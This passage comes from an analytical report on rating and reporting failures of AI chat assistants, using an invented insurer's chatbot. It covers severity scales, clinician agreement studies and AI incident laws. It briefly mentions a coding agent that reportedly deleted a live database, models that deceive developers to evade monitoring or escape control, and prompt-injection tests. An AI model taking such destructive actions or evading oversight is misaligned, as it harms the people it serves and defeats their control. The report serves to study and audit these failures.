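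Real harm occurred in 38% of the records, but this percentage depends on which kinds of records are included, so it is not the share of agent failures that cause harm. Real harm occurred in 179 of the 202 records of attacks in the field and of failures without an attacker, but in only 5 of the 285 vulnerabilities and demonstrations, which came mainly from researchers. If researchers publish more demonstrations next year, the overall percentage will fall even if agents become more dangerous. A few prolific sources also affect the results. Among the 336 records in which a generative system itself acted, 24% involved real harm, but excluding the ten largest sources raises that to 40%.

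A record can also cover either a single victim or a campaign with thousands of downloads. Sidhu and colleagues list how to count a recurring failure, as one incident or many, as an open problem. The failures that affected the insurer's ten customers might count as one incident in a public database, because one missing page probably caused them all, but they count as ten in a rate per conversation.

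Kumar and colleagues disclose that their employer sells security products for AI agents, which gives it an interest in how they select and label cases. A second person reviewed every record but could see the original labels, so the review does not measure whether two people working independently would agree.

The registry is more useful for designing tests. It contains 92 failures that no attacker provoked, such as a coding agent that reportedly deleted a company's live database. By contrast, all 1,054 cases in InjecAgent, a widely used security test for agents, involve an attacker who hides instructions in text the agent reads. An insurer that relied on such a test could get a high score without testing how its assistant handles ordinary customer questions.

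## How the severity of a failure is rated

Call centres separated serious errors from trivial ones long before chat assistants existed, because a scoring form that weights every item equally can give absurd results. Suppose a reviewer scores the chest-pain conversation on 20 such items. The assistant greeted the customer, found his policy, replied in two seconds and made no spelling mistakes. It fails only the item "gave safe advice", so it scores 95%.

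COPC, a consultancy that has set standards for contact centres since 1996, avoids this result by marking some errors as critical. Under COPC's *High Performance Management Techniques Student Manual* (2024), one critical error makes the entire contact fail, but a non-critical error does not. The rule is strict because good work elsewhere in a conversation cannot make up for a critical error. For example, a polite greeting does not make up for an error that leads a man to stay at home with a heart attack.

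### Critical errors in call centres

COPC divides critical errors into three classes, and different people decide what belongs in each. The examples from the insurer are invented.

| Class | Who identifies the errors | Example at the insurer |
|---|---|---|
| Customer-critical | Customers, through surveys and complaints | The assistant quotes an old excess |
| Business-critical | Business leaders | The assistant promises a payment that the policy does not cover, and the insurer honours it |
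| Compliance-critical | The legal or compliance department | The assistant reveals another person's claim |

An error can belong to more than one class. The advice to the man with chest pain is customer-critical, and it may also be compliance-critical, because COPC's *Compliance Critical Error* lists misleading information about policies as an example.

Reviewers answer each item with yes, no or not applicable, and the company reports each class separately. COPC's *Improve Your Customer Experience* shows why with the example of a contact centre that had an overall quality score of 86%. None of its contacts had compliance-critical errors, but 30% had business-critical errors and 40% had customer-critical errors. A manager who saw only the overall score would not know that customer-critical errors were so common.

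COPC also rates a contact separately from who is to blame. If an employee does everything correctly but a company policy prevents a solution, the contact is rated a failure without counting against the employee. The reviewer records the cause in a separate field. An auditor should do the same, because the advice to wait is equally dangerous whether the model misread the message or the search function missed a page.

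COPC uses "critical" much more broadly than an audit does. Its *Customer Critical Error* includes long waits and repeated requests for the same information. Under this definition, the insurer might have tens of thousands of critical errors a month, too many to investigate individually. The auditor can use the rule that one critical error fails the conversation, but she needs a finer scale to decide which errors are critical.

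### Weighted scales

Translation reviewers use such a scale in Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), a scheme for rating human or machine translations. They give each error one of four grades. Localazy's *Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM)* lists the penalty points for each grade. Organisations can choose their own penalty points, and the European Parliament's *Calculation of Quality Mark* (2024) assigns very different ones to the same four grades.

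| Grade | Localazy | European Parliament | The Parliament's definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0 | No effect | A comment, not an error |
| Minor | 1 | 50 | Does not affect whether readers can use or understand the text |
| Major | 5 | 150 | Affects whether they can use or understand it |
| Critical | 25, or automatic failure | 1,500 | Makes the text unfit for use |

A critical error therefore counts as much as 25 minor ones on one scale and 30 on the other. The scales differ more on major errors, with five equal to a critical error on Localazy's scale and ten on the Parliament's. These ratios are judgments about what matters to the reader, and no measurement can show which is right.

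The translation software translate5 turns the points into a score, which cannot fall below zero:

score = (1 − penalty points / number of words) × 100

If the assistant's replies in the chest-pain conversation add up to 500 words, one critical error adds 25 penalty points, or 5 per 100 words, and the score is 95. A conversation of the same length with 25 clumsy phrases also scores 95. If the assistant had written 5,000 words, the score with the same dangerous advice would be 99.5. MQM's option of automatic failure removes this problem for a single text, and works like COPC's rule.

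Adding up points over a month makes the problem worse. Suppose the assistant repeats its greeting in 50,000 conversations, and each counts as one minor error. With Localazy's weights, the repeated greetings add up to 50,000 points and the 100 critical failures to 2,500. A manager who ranks problems by total points would fix the greeting first.

W3C's *MQM Terminology* describes an option to count a recurring error fewer times than it occurs. If the insurer counted the greeting once for the whole month, it would deduct only one point. This is reasonable when a translator misspells the same name throughout a book, because one correction fixes it everywhere. In an audit, it would hide how many customers encountered the failure.

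### Multiplying severity by frequency

Engineers often use failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) to decide which possible failures of a product or process to deal with first. They list the ways it could fail and rate each from 1 to 10 for severity, occurrence and detectability. A high number for detectability means that the failure is hard to detect. They then multiply the three:

risk priority number = severity × occurrence × detectability

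Suppose the insurer adds a check that catches most replies telling people with chest pain to wait. An engineer might rate the remaining failure 10 for severity, 1 for occurrence and 2 for detectability. The assistant also often gives outdated opening hours for branch offices, which the engineer rates 3, 8 and 4.

| Failure | Severity | Occurrence | Detectability | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice to wait with chest pain | 10 | 1 | 2 | 20 |
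| Outdated opening hours | 3 | 8 | 4 | 96 |

The opening-hours failure ranks far higher than the dangerous advice, although the advice may kill someone. Even if the new check failed completely and detectability rose to 10, the dangerous advice would score only 100, barely more than the opening-hours failure.

Multiplying the FMEA ratings treats them as quantities, but they only put failures in order. A severity of 10 is not about three times as bad as a severity of 3. As a result, a failure that causes a death can get a low product because it is rare. FMEA still makes a team think about frequency and detection, and the product can help to order the work on non-critical failures. The auditor should first rate severity on its own and remove the critical failures from the list to be ordered this way.

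### What doctors found in AI-written notes

In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025) had doctors grade errors in medical notes that GPT-4 wrote from transcripts of mock consultations with family doctors. Across 18 experiments, they mostly varied the model's instructions. Fifty doctors took part, with two checking each of the 450 notes sentence by sentence. An error was "major" if, left uncorrected, it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment. A senior clinician settled disagreements.

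| Type of error | Sentences checked | Errors | Major errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented or unsupported statement | 12,999 in the notes | 191 (1.47%) | 84 (44% of errors) |
| Relevant information left out | 49,590 in the transcripts | 1,712 (3.45%) | 286 (17% of errors) |

Asgari and colleagues stress that an invented statement was much more likely to be major than an omission. But omissions were so common that they produced more than three times as many major errors. A reviewer who looks only for false statements would miss most of the serious problems. In the chest-pain conversation, too, a large part of the failure is that the assistant didn't tell the man to call an ambulance.

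Grading also changed the comparison between versions. One revised set of instructions produced slightly more invented statements than the original, mostly minor ones, but fewer omissions of both grades. Counting only invented statements would have made the revision look worse.

For major errors, Asgari and colleagues added a scale of consequences adapted from medical device safety. The scale is based on how bad an injury is, whether the patient should recover soon, and whether the error affects one patient or several. An error that could kill one patient is rated "major", and one that could kill several is rated "catastrophic". They combined this rating with the likelihood of the error, but their lowest likelihood category covers everything below 1%. At one in 10,000 conversations, all of the insurer's critical failures would fall into that category, even if they became 50 times as common.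 A system with a million conversations a month needs much finer likelihood categories.

The percentages do not apply to a chat assistant, because a doctor can correct a summary before anyone acts on it, whereas the insurer's customer reads the reply and decides alone. The model also dates from 2023.

*How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (Roy Chowdhury and Garimella, 2026) is closer to the insurer's case. The study collected real ChatGPT conversations from 1,252 paid volunteers in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, and identified 15,555 about health. A model judge rated each reply for the likelihood and severity of harm and the adequacy of any safeguards, then gave it an overall safety score from 1 to 7. Each conversation received the score of its worst reply, much as one critical error fails a contact under COPC's rule.

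Depending on the country, 21% to 26% of the conversations scored 3 or lower, which the researchers called high-risk. Only 4% to 6% scored 1. The researchers chose the cut-off, so "high-risk" does not mean what "critical" means in an audit. One researcher read 128 of the high-risk conversations and found a concrete fault in each, which is some evidence that the judge rarely raised false alarms. They did not check how many dangerous replies the judge had missed.

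### A rule for the insurer

The insurer's auditor can write a rule that grades the possible harm as minor, moderate or serious without any multiplication. Minor harm is an inconvenience. Moderate harm is a real but limited loss, such as an unexpected bill. Serious harm includes death, severe injury and financial ruin. A failure is critical if it is rated serious after five questions.

1. Possible harm: what is the worst that could realistically happen because of the failure? The answer sets the starting grade.
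2. Reversibility: can someone undo the harm? If not, moderate becomes serious.
3. Vulnerability: is the affected person less able than most to cope with the harm, for instance because of illness, debt or age? If so, moderate becomes serious.
4. Reliance: could a customer act on the reply? If it is so garbled that nobody could, the failure is minor. The auditor skips this question when the harm does not depend on what the customer does, as with a leak of personal data.
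5. Number affected: how many people could this one failure harm? If there are many, moderate becomes serious.

The fifth question is about a single failure, such as one reply that exposes a list of 2,000 customers. The auditor separately records how many conversations have the same failure (its frequency), and does not rate minor harm as more severe because it occurs often.

| Conversation | Possible harm | Can someone undo it? | Vulnerable person? | Could a customer rely on it? | People harmed | Result |
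|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant tells a man with chest pain to wait for a decision on his claim | Death | No | Yes, acutely ill | Yes | 1 | Critical |
| The assistant tells a mother whose baby is hard to wake to book a routine appointment; an employee sees the chat and phones her within a minute | Death | No | Yes, an infant | Yes | 1 | Critical, near miss |
| The assistant shows a stranger another customer's claim for psychiatric treatment | Loss of privacy (moderate) | No | Probably | Not needed | 1 | Critical |
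| The assistant quotes last year's excess, which is $150 too low | Unexpected bill (moderate) | Yes, the insurer can pay the difference | No sign of it | Yes | 1 | Non-critical |
| The assistant opens all five replies with the same welcome | Annoyance (minor) | Not needed | No sign of it | Not needed | 1 | Non-critical |

The baby in the near miss was not harmed because an employee happened to be watching. The assistant could give the same advice at night, when nobody staffs the queue, so the rating remains critical. Industries that have long dealt with serious accidents collect near misses systematically. Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted system that does this for AI, so the insurer would have to keep its own list.

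The repeated greeting remains non-critical even if it appears in 50,000 conversations a month. If each customer loses ten seconds, the total is about 139 hours a month, which is a good reason to change the instructions.

A non-critical failure can still be expensive. If the assistant tells 3,000 customers the wrong excess, the insurer may owe them $450,000. The auditor also needs a threshold for total losses, like the materiality threshold in the EU's audit rules. If losses exceed it, she should report a widespread non-critical failure, because the insurer can correct a document and repay customers, whereas each chest-pain conversation may call for an immediate phone call.

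### Context and unknown outcomes

The same words can be harmless or dangerous depending on the conversation. The scale that Transius at the University of Geneva uses for translation errors allows a punctuation error to be critical in a sensitive passage and insignificant elsewhere. At the insurer, quoting the wrong excess becomes critical if the customer writes that she is in debt and can only just afford an operation at the quoted price.

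Roy Chowdhury and Garimella measured the effect of context by having the judge rate 5,657 conversations twice, the second time with a profile of what the user had revealed in earlier conversations, such as a chronic illness. About a quarter of the conversations first rated low-risk became high-risk, while only 6% to 10% of the high-risk ones became low-risk. The share rated high-risk rose most for fitness advice, from 28–38% to 55–68%, since lifting weights is safe for most adults but not soon after surgery.

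The one-quarter figure may be too high. A judge that has just read a list of illnesses may overrate the danger, and the researchers' reading of 128 conversations tested only the ratings made without profiles. But the direction is plausible, and vulnerable users are not rare. *Who's in Charge?* found signs of severe vulnerability in about one in 300 conversations with Claude. At that rate, the insurer would have more than 3,000 such conversations a month.

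Reviewers should therefore read the whole conversation, not just the suspect reply, and see relevant facts that the insurer holds, such as the customer's age, if privacy rules allow it. They also need to judge whether the assistant failed separately from how severe the failure was. An assistant that could not have known about a heart condition may not have failed when it recommended exercise. If it did fail, for example by not asking an obvious question, the severity depends on what could have happened to this customer.

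Auditors often don't know what happened after a failure. If they rated only confirmed harm, the chest-pain failure would have counted as harmless until the daughter's complaint arrived.

The auditor should rate the harm that was possible when the assistant replied, and record the actual outcome in a separate field that allows "unknown". She may need both, since some legal definitions of a serious incident require harm that has already occurred. The drawback of rating possible harm is that an imaginative reviewer can connect almost any error to a death. For example, a customer who gets the wrong opening hours could have an accident on a second trip. To keep ratings realistic, the auditor can ask reviewers to explain in two sentences how the reply would lead to the harm, and reject any explanation that depends on an unrelated misfortune.

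### Disagreement between reviewers

Even with a written rule, two reviewers may rate the same conversation differently. The simplest measure of agreement is the share of conversations to which they give the same rating, but this share can be high by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for that:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement between two raters, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. When Roy Chowdhury and Garimella tested a model that sorted health conversations by topic, it agreed with a human reader on 82% of 100 messages. Chance would have produced 17% agreement, so kappa was (0.82 − 0.17) / (1 − 0.17), or 0.78.

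Correcting for chance agreement matters most when a rating is rare. Suppose two reviewers read the same 1,000 suspect conversations and each marks 20 as critical, but they have only 10 of those in common. They agree on 980 conversations, or 98%. Chance agreement is already 96.08%, because both call almost everything non-critical, so kappa is only 0.49. An auditor who reported only the 98% agreement would conceal that each reviewer rated as non-critical half of the conversations the other marked critical.

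Clinicians whose ratings agree well overall can still give opposite ratings to the same mental health conversation. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026), clinicians rated 90 simulated conversations on five aspects of safety, with three clinicians for each conversation. They saw a high potential for harm in 23.9% of the ratings. Their agreement was 0.77 on a scale that runs up to 1, which is good for this kind of judgment. Yet when they disagreed, the most common pattern was that one clinician saw best practice where another saw a high potential for harm.

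Agreement was lower in *SAFE-Teen* (2026), which tests how chatbots respond to adolescents. Ten clinicians completed two rounds of calibration, in which they rated the same cases and discussed their differences. Three clinicians rated each conversation, and their agreement was 0.55 by Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic similar to kappa that works for more than two raters. Researchers often treat values of at least 0.67 as acceptable and at least 0.80 as good. Much of the disagreement was about whether a criterion applied to the conversation.

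The lowest agreement between raters comes from Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*. Three psychiatrists rated 360 chatbot replies to invented messages after a 90-minute calibration session. Their agreement on the severity of potential harm was no better than chance (alpha = −0.001). Across all eight aspects they rated, they disagreed more about replies on suicide and self-harm than about replies on most other topics.

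The alpha for severity probably overstates how much the psychiatrists disagreed. One psychiatrist's severity ratings averaged 4.73 on a five-point scale, and when ratings bunch together like this, alpha can be very low even if raters are seldom far apart. Their severity ratings were typically within about half a point of the average for the same reply. They disagreed much more clearly on professional boundaries, where one psychiatrist gave a 2 to 163 of the 170 replies that another had given a 4. In interviews, the stricter psychiatrist explained that a reply needed to remind the user that it came from an AI and not a professional. The more lenient one was satisfied if the reply suggested professional help and did not claim to be therapy.

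Jafari and colleagues conclude that such differences reflect incompatible clinical philosophies that better measurement cannot resolve. They may be right about what counts as good care, but an audit doesn't require agreement on that. The insurer can decide in advance whether the assistant must identify itself as an AI, and both psychiatrists could then apply the rule even if one of them disliked it.

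Splitting severity into simple questions helps reviewers agree, but not always. In *From Clinical Judgment to Checkable Rules* (Lyu, Wislocki and colleagues, 2026), two trainee psychologists rated how serious the situation was in 94 user messages. They chose the same level for 59, with a kappa of 0.51, and were at most one level apart for 89. They also judged whether each of four safety rules applied. Kappa was 0.72 for the rule against encouraging self-harm or disordered eating, but only 0.50 for the rule on referring people to a professional. The auditor should test each of her five questions this way before relying on it, and rewrite any that reviewers interpret differently.

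The auditor also has to decide how to combine ratings when reviewers disagree. In *First, do NOHARM* (2025), a test of medical advice from AI systems, a recommendation counted as severe only if all the physicians rating it agreed. Otherwise its severity dropped by one grade. This rule guards against false alarms but can greatly reduce the number of failures counted as critical. If three reviewers read all 100 of the insurer's critical failures and each independently recognises 80% of them, all three will agree on only about 51 on average.

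| Rule for calling a failure critical | Critical failures counted |
|---|---|
| All three reviewers agree | 51 |
| At least two agree | 90 |
| At least one says so | 99 |

The rule for combining reviewers' ratings can halve the number of failures counted as critical. The most cautious rule, which counts a failure as critical if any reviewer rates it so, also produces the most false alarms. A sensible compromise is to send every conversation with at least one critical rating to a senior reviewer. The audit report should state which rule was used and give the counts under the alternatives.

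### The provider's interest in low ratings

A critical rating costs the insurer money, because someone has to investigate, inform the customer and perhaps switch off part of the assistant. In doubtful cases the insurer's staff can easily defend a rating of "moderate", so they can keep the count of critical failures low without lying.

The medical summary study has a similar weakness. Asgari and colleagues all worked for Tortus AI, whose product uses such notes, and two of them scored the impact of the errors on patients' safety. Outside doctors checked the notes first, which makes the study more credible, but the company's own clinicians then reviewed all of those doctors' annotations. Nothing in the results proves that the ratings were too lenient, but readers have less reason to trust a low rating from someone who benefits from it.

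The auditor can limit this influence by setting the rule before anyone sees the conversations and by having the insurer keep a record of every change of rating and who made it. She should also re-rate a random sample of the non-critical cases herself. Suppose the insurer's staff review 500 suspect conversations and rate 60 as critical. The auditor rereads 100 of the other 440 and finds 5 that are critical under the rule. At that rate, the staff missed about 22 critical cases among the 440, though with such a small sample the number could plausibly be anywhere from 7 to 50.

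Auditors can also rate failures too severely, since nobody blames them for being too strict. If they call 5,000 conversations a month critical, the insurer's staff will soon treat the label as routine, and the man with chest pain may wait in a long queue for his phone call. The auditor should therefore also have another reviewer rate a sample of the conversations she called critical, without seeing her ratings.

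## When the law treats a failure as a serious incident

The insurer's auditor rates the harm that a failure could have caused. Most laws on AI incidents require a company to notify an authority only after harm has occurred, and each law covers only certain companies. An auditor can therefore rate a failure as critical even when the company has no legal duty to report it.

The EU's AI Act contains two reporting duties, and California, New York and Illinois have one each.

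| Rule | Who must report | What triggers the duty | Do near misses count? | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 73 | Provider of a high-risk system | Death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of laws protecting fundamental rights; serious harm to property or the environment | No | 15 days; 10 after a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | National market surveillance authority, or the EU's AI Office for some systems |
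| AI Act, Article 55, and the code of practice | Provider of a general-purpose model with systemic risk | A serious incident involving the model | Mostly not | "Without undue delay"; in the code, 2, 5, 10 or 15 days | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| California, SB 53 | Developer of a frontier model | A "critical safety incident" | Only if a model deceives its developer in a way that raises catastrophic risk | 15 days after discovery | Office of Emergency Services |
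| New York, RAISE Act | As in California | As in California | As in California | 72 hours after the developer establishes or reasonably believes that an incident occurred | An office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Illinois, SB 315 | As in California | As in California | As in California | 72 hours after the developer has grounds for a reasonable belief | Emergency Management Agency and Attorney General |

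In all three states, a developer that discovers an imminent risk of death or serious injury must also alert a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The state laws define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, so they apply to the company that developed the insurer's model but not to the insurer.

### Duties in force in December 2026

Only two of the five duties clearly apply in December 2026. SB 53 has been in force since January. The Article 55 duty also applies, because the Digital Omnibus left the rules for general-purpose models on schedule when it amended the AI Act in 2026 and postponed other parts, according to the National Law Review. Providers can sign the voluntary code of practice to show how they meet those rules. The European Commission has published a template for the incident reports, and filing one is not an admission of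 wrongdoing, as act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains.

The New York and Illinois laws take effect on January 1, 2027. New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

The start date of Article 73 is less clear. *AI Act Documents* on artificialintelligenceact.eu still gives August 2, 2026. But the Omnibus postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 or August 2028, and Article 73's duty to report incidents with those systems most likely starts at the same time. This is not certain, because White & Case describes the delay as covering Chapter III of the Act, and Article 73 is in Chapter IX.

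### The European definition

Under the European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025), serious harm to health includes a life-threatening illness, a temporary or permanent impairment of a body function, and any condition that requires a hospital stay. The system can also cause the harm indirectly. In one of the Commission's examples, a system wrongly classifies a patient as low-risk, and a doctor then misses an illness that would otherwise have been easy to identify.

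If the man with chest pain ended up in hospital because he waited, his case would meet this definition. The Commission limits indirect causes to situations where people use a system as intended or misuse it in a reasonably foreseeable way. An insurer can easily foresee that customers will mention symptoms when they ask about emergency cover.

The definition is narrower for fundamental rights. The Act does not require a breach of these rights to be serious, but the Commission's draft guidance from September 2025 would limit reporting to breaches that significantly interfere with rights on a large scale, such as when a recruitment system excludes candidates by ethnicity. Showing a stranger one customer's claim for psychiatric treatment would fall outside this reading, although the auditor rates that failure as critical. The final guidance could differ.

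Article 73 also restricts how a company may repair its system. Suppose the duty applied to the insurer, and the daughter's email of August 3 had said that her father was in hospital because of the delay. The insurer would have until August 18 to report, and could send an incomplete report first. It would want to add the missing page on emergencies immediately, but a provider must inform the authorities before altering a system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. The Commission's examples of such alterations include reconfiguring the components involved and changing log files. The insurer could save a copy of the documents and logs, notify the authority of the planned change, and repair the search function the same day.

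According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the AI Office replaces the national authority as supervisor of systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and of systems that are part of a very large online platform or search engine.

### The American definition

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

1. Someone accesses, changes or steals a frontier model's weights without permission, and this results in death or bodily injury.
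2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. A loss of control over a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The definition covers only incidents in which the model does one of three things: gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; commits a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight; or evades the control of its developer or user. Mistaken medical advice would not qualify, even if it killed more than 50 people, because it involves none of these.

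The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* adopt this definition almost word for word. The main difference is when the deadline starts. New York's governor had proposed California's 15 days and a duty to report only once an incident had definitely happened. Legislators secured a 72-hour deadline that starts once a developer reasonably believes an incident has happened, according to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025). A developer in New York that finds strong signs of an incident on a Monday will therefore have to report it by Thursday, even if its investigation takes another month.

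California's legislators explained in the law itself why they concentrated on catastrophes. They wanted to alert the authorities to serious risks from the most advanced systems without burdening smaller companies, and to let the government respond if a model develops dangerous capabilities. This focus fits what a developer can observe, since it may well discover that someone has stolen its weights but seldom knows what happened to an insurance customer after a conversation. Ordinary harm is already subject to consumer protection and liability law, under which a tribunal held Air Canada responsible for its chatbot's false statement. But such cases usually start with a victim's complaint, so they don't show the authorities how often chat assistants fail.

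### Three failures under these laws

The table shows how the laws would apply to three failures if all five duties were in force. The Article 73 column also assumes that the assistant is a high-risk system.

| Failure | Audit rating | Article 73 | Article 55 | The three state laws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A customer with chest pain follows the advice to wait and has to go to hospital with a heart attack | Critical | Yes, within 15 days, or 10 if he dies | Possibly, if the model contributed | No, because nobody lost control of the model and one injury is not a catastrophe |
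| A fault exposes 20,000 customers' conversations, many with medical details | Critical | Probably, as a large-scale breach of data protection law | Possibly, if the model was involved | No, because conversations are not model weights |
| The assistant quotes 3,000 customers an excess that is $150 too low | Non-critical, but widespread | Probably not | Probably not | No |

In reality, the insurer's assistant is probably not high-risk, so the insurer would not have to report any of the three under Article 73. The model's developer might have to report the first under Article 55, but the main cause was the insurer's search function. The developer does not run that function and might never hear of the case.

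A failure that no AI law covers may still fall under other laws, so an auditor should also check the rules on data protection and financial services. In the EU, for example, a company must normally report a leak of personal data to the data protection authority within 72 hours of learning about it, unless the leak is unlikely to put people at risk.

The near miss with the baby is also critical in the audit, but none of the five duties covers it, because an employee prevented the harm. The duties also don't cover most conversations whose outcome is unknown. If 8 of the month's 100 critical failures led to serious injuries, a law like Article 73 would produce at most 8 reports, and fewer if the insurer didn't learn of all 8.

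### Rules for companion chatbots

California's SB 243, signed in October 2025, covers companion chatbots, which respond like a human and can meet a user's social needs over many conversations. Since January 1, 2026, their operators have needed a protocol for preventing the chatbot from producing content about suicide or self-harm. The protocol must include referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service, and operators must publish its details. New York has required a similar protocol for AI companions since November 2025, but its law has no reporting duty.

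Under SB 243 as signed, operators must report to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention every year from July 1, 2027. The report must give the number of crisis referrals in the previous calendar year and describe the operator's protocols for dealing with suicidal thoughts. It may not contain personal information about users.

The number of referrals is a poor measure of how often a chatbot fails. Suppose 1,000 users of each of two chatbots express suicidal thoughts in a year. One chatbot refers 900 to a crisis service and the other refers 400. The second operator reports the lower number, which could look reassuring, but its chatbot missed 600 users. To find such failures, an auditor would have to look for conversations where the chatbot should have made a referral but did not.

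If a customer told an insurer's assistant that he wanted to die, and the assistant replied with the cancellation terms of his life insurance, the auditor would rate the failure as critical. SB 243 would not require the insurer to report it, because the law excludes chatbots that companies use only for customer service. The laws on frontier models would not require a report either.

### Proposals for escalation criteria

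*Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) proposes eight criteria for deciding whether an AI incident needs an international response. An assessor first checks whether AI contributed to the incident and whether an existing exclusion applies, for instance for military systems. Incidents in which AI helps with weapons of mass destruction, a model's weights are stolen or the developer loses control are escalated immediately, even if nobody has been hurt. In other cases the assessor groups incidents with the same root cause and rates the type and severity of the harm. The remaining criteria are whether the harm is spreading across borders, whether it will do permanent damage abroad, and whether a near miss has revealed a weakness that other systems share. The result is "escalate", "alert" or "discard".

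The grouping step comes from the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which regulates IT failures at financial companies. Its detailed rules require companies to add up incidents that share a root cause. The thresholds include more than 100,000 affected clients or 10% of users, a duration of over 24 hours, effects in at least two EU countries, and a financial impact of over €100,000. SB 53 has no rule for adding up incidents and refers to a "single incident".

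One unexpected $150 bill from the wrong excess would be too small to interest any authority, but the same outdated document caused all 3,000 bills. Together they come to $450,000, which is well above DORA's financial threshold. DORA also applies to insurers in the EU, but it is less clear whether a wrong answer from a chat assistant counts as an IT incident, because the law deals mainly with outages and security breaches.

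The ten confirmed chest-pain conversations would also form one group, but they would still not need an international response under the proposed criteria, because the harm is limited to one country. If other insurers used the same search software, the assessor might issue an alert.

Gomez and colleagues tried the criteria on ten documented incidents. Five led to escalation, two to an alert and three to no response. In one of the five, users of the chatbot Grok made sexualised images of people who had not consented, at a peak of about 6,700 an hour. A single image might rate 2 or 3 on the five-level severity scale, but Gomez and colleagues rated the whole series 4 or 5.

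This result depended on the assessors' judgment. Escalation on grounds of severity requires level 4, but by the scale's own numerical descriptions the images did not reach level 4 in any category of harm. The assessors had also designed the criteria themselves, and they acknowledge that others might judge differently. The exercise provides weaker evidence for this result than for the claim that existing severity scales handle psychological harm and loss of dignity badly.

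Gomez and colleagues also criticise SB 53 for requiring confirmed harm when someone steals a model's weights. They quote the definition from its whistleblower rules, where property damage is enough. The definition for incident reports requires death or bodily injury, so their criticism applies even more strongly there.

Some harms, such as emotional dependence on a chatbot, have no clear beginning or end. Gomez and colleagues cite OpenAI's estimate that about 0.07% of weekly ChatGPT users, or around 500,000 people, show signs of severe mental health problems. A rule that treated this as an incident would always be triggered. Gomez and colleagues propose that companies measure such harms continuously and notify the authorities when the rate rises abnormally or crosses a fixed limit. The fixed limit is essential because checking only for rises would miss a harm that has been constant since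 launch, as it would in drift detection.

### Broad and narrow thresholds

The main argument for narrow thresholds is that authorities can handle a limited number of reports. The Commission warns in its draft guidance that a broad definition could produce a flow of reports that require no action. If 500 companies ran assistants like the insurer's and reported every critical failure, the authorities would receive 50,000 reports a month. A threshold based on actual harm is also easier to enforce. SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million, which are hard to justify if even trained reviewers disagree about how much harm a reply could have caused.

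The argument for broad thresholds is that companies may not see whether a failure caused harm. The insurer has the conversation about chest pain but does not know what happened to the man afterwards, while his doctor knows about the heart attack but may never hear of the chatbot. Gomez and colleagues call this "detection asymmetry". A duty to report only confirmed harm can even reward companies for not contacting affected customers, because they will have fewer incidents to report. Broad thresholds also let authorities learn from near misses before anyone dies. Sidhu and colleagues leave open whether events without actual harm should count as incidents.

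Lawmakers could combine the two by requiring quick individual reports of confirmed serious harm and regular totals for all other critical failures, including near misses and cases with an unknown outcome. The insurer's 100 failures a month would take up a few lines in a quarterly report. These totals would be comparable only if companies used the same definition of "critical" and searched their logs equally carefully. Otherwise, a company could appear to have a more dangerous assistant because it searched more thoroughly.

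## How flagged conversations become confirmed critical failures

To find the critical failures it reports, a company uses software to flag suspicious conversations, and people then examine a small fraction of the flagged conversations.

Suppose that after the daughter's complaint, the insurer adds an automatic check for medical emergencies and runs it on the July logs. The chest-pain conversation then passes through five stages.

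| Stage | Input | Output for the chest-pain conversation | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic flag | All 1,000,000 conversations | A flag, because the customer wrote "chest pain" | Misses "my heart feels funny"; flags a question about the price of a chest X-ray |
| Model judge | The flagged conversation and the severity rule | "Probably critical", with a quotation of the advice to wait | Accepts the advice because it describes the claims procedure correctly |
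| Human review | The conversation, the judge's reasons and facts about the customer | A confirmed critical failure | After hundreds of false alarms, the reviewer skims and closes the case |
| Search for the cause | The full log, and repeated runs with changed documents | The search function missed the page on emergencies | Blames the model |
| Decision to act | The confirmed failure and its cause | A phone call to the customer, and a repair | Everyone assumes that someone else will call |

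The insurer should phone the customer as soon as a reviewer confirms the failure, without waiting to learn the cause. Errors at the top of the table are the hardest to notice because nobody at a later stage sees a conversation that the flag missed.

### Why most flags are false alarms

Suppose the check flags 90% of the month's 100 critical failures and wrongly flags 1% of the other 999,900 conversations. This sounds accurate, but the numbers are discouraging:

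real failures flagged = 100 × 0.90 = 90

false alarms = 999,900 × 0.01 = 9,999

share of flags that are real = 90 / (90 + 9,999) ≈ 0.9%

The insurer gets 10,089 flags, more than 99% of them false alarms, and still misses 10 critical failures. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) points out that doctors face the same problem with tests for rare diseases. If a disease affects one person in 10,000, even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

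Most automatic checks score each conversation and flag those above a threshold, which the insurer can adjust. The table is based on invented but plausible error rates and a reading time of two minutes per flagged conversation.

| Threshold | Real failures flagged | Other conversations flagged | All flags | Share of flags that are real | Failures missed | Reading time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
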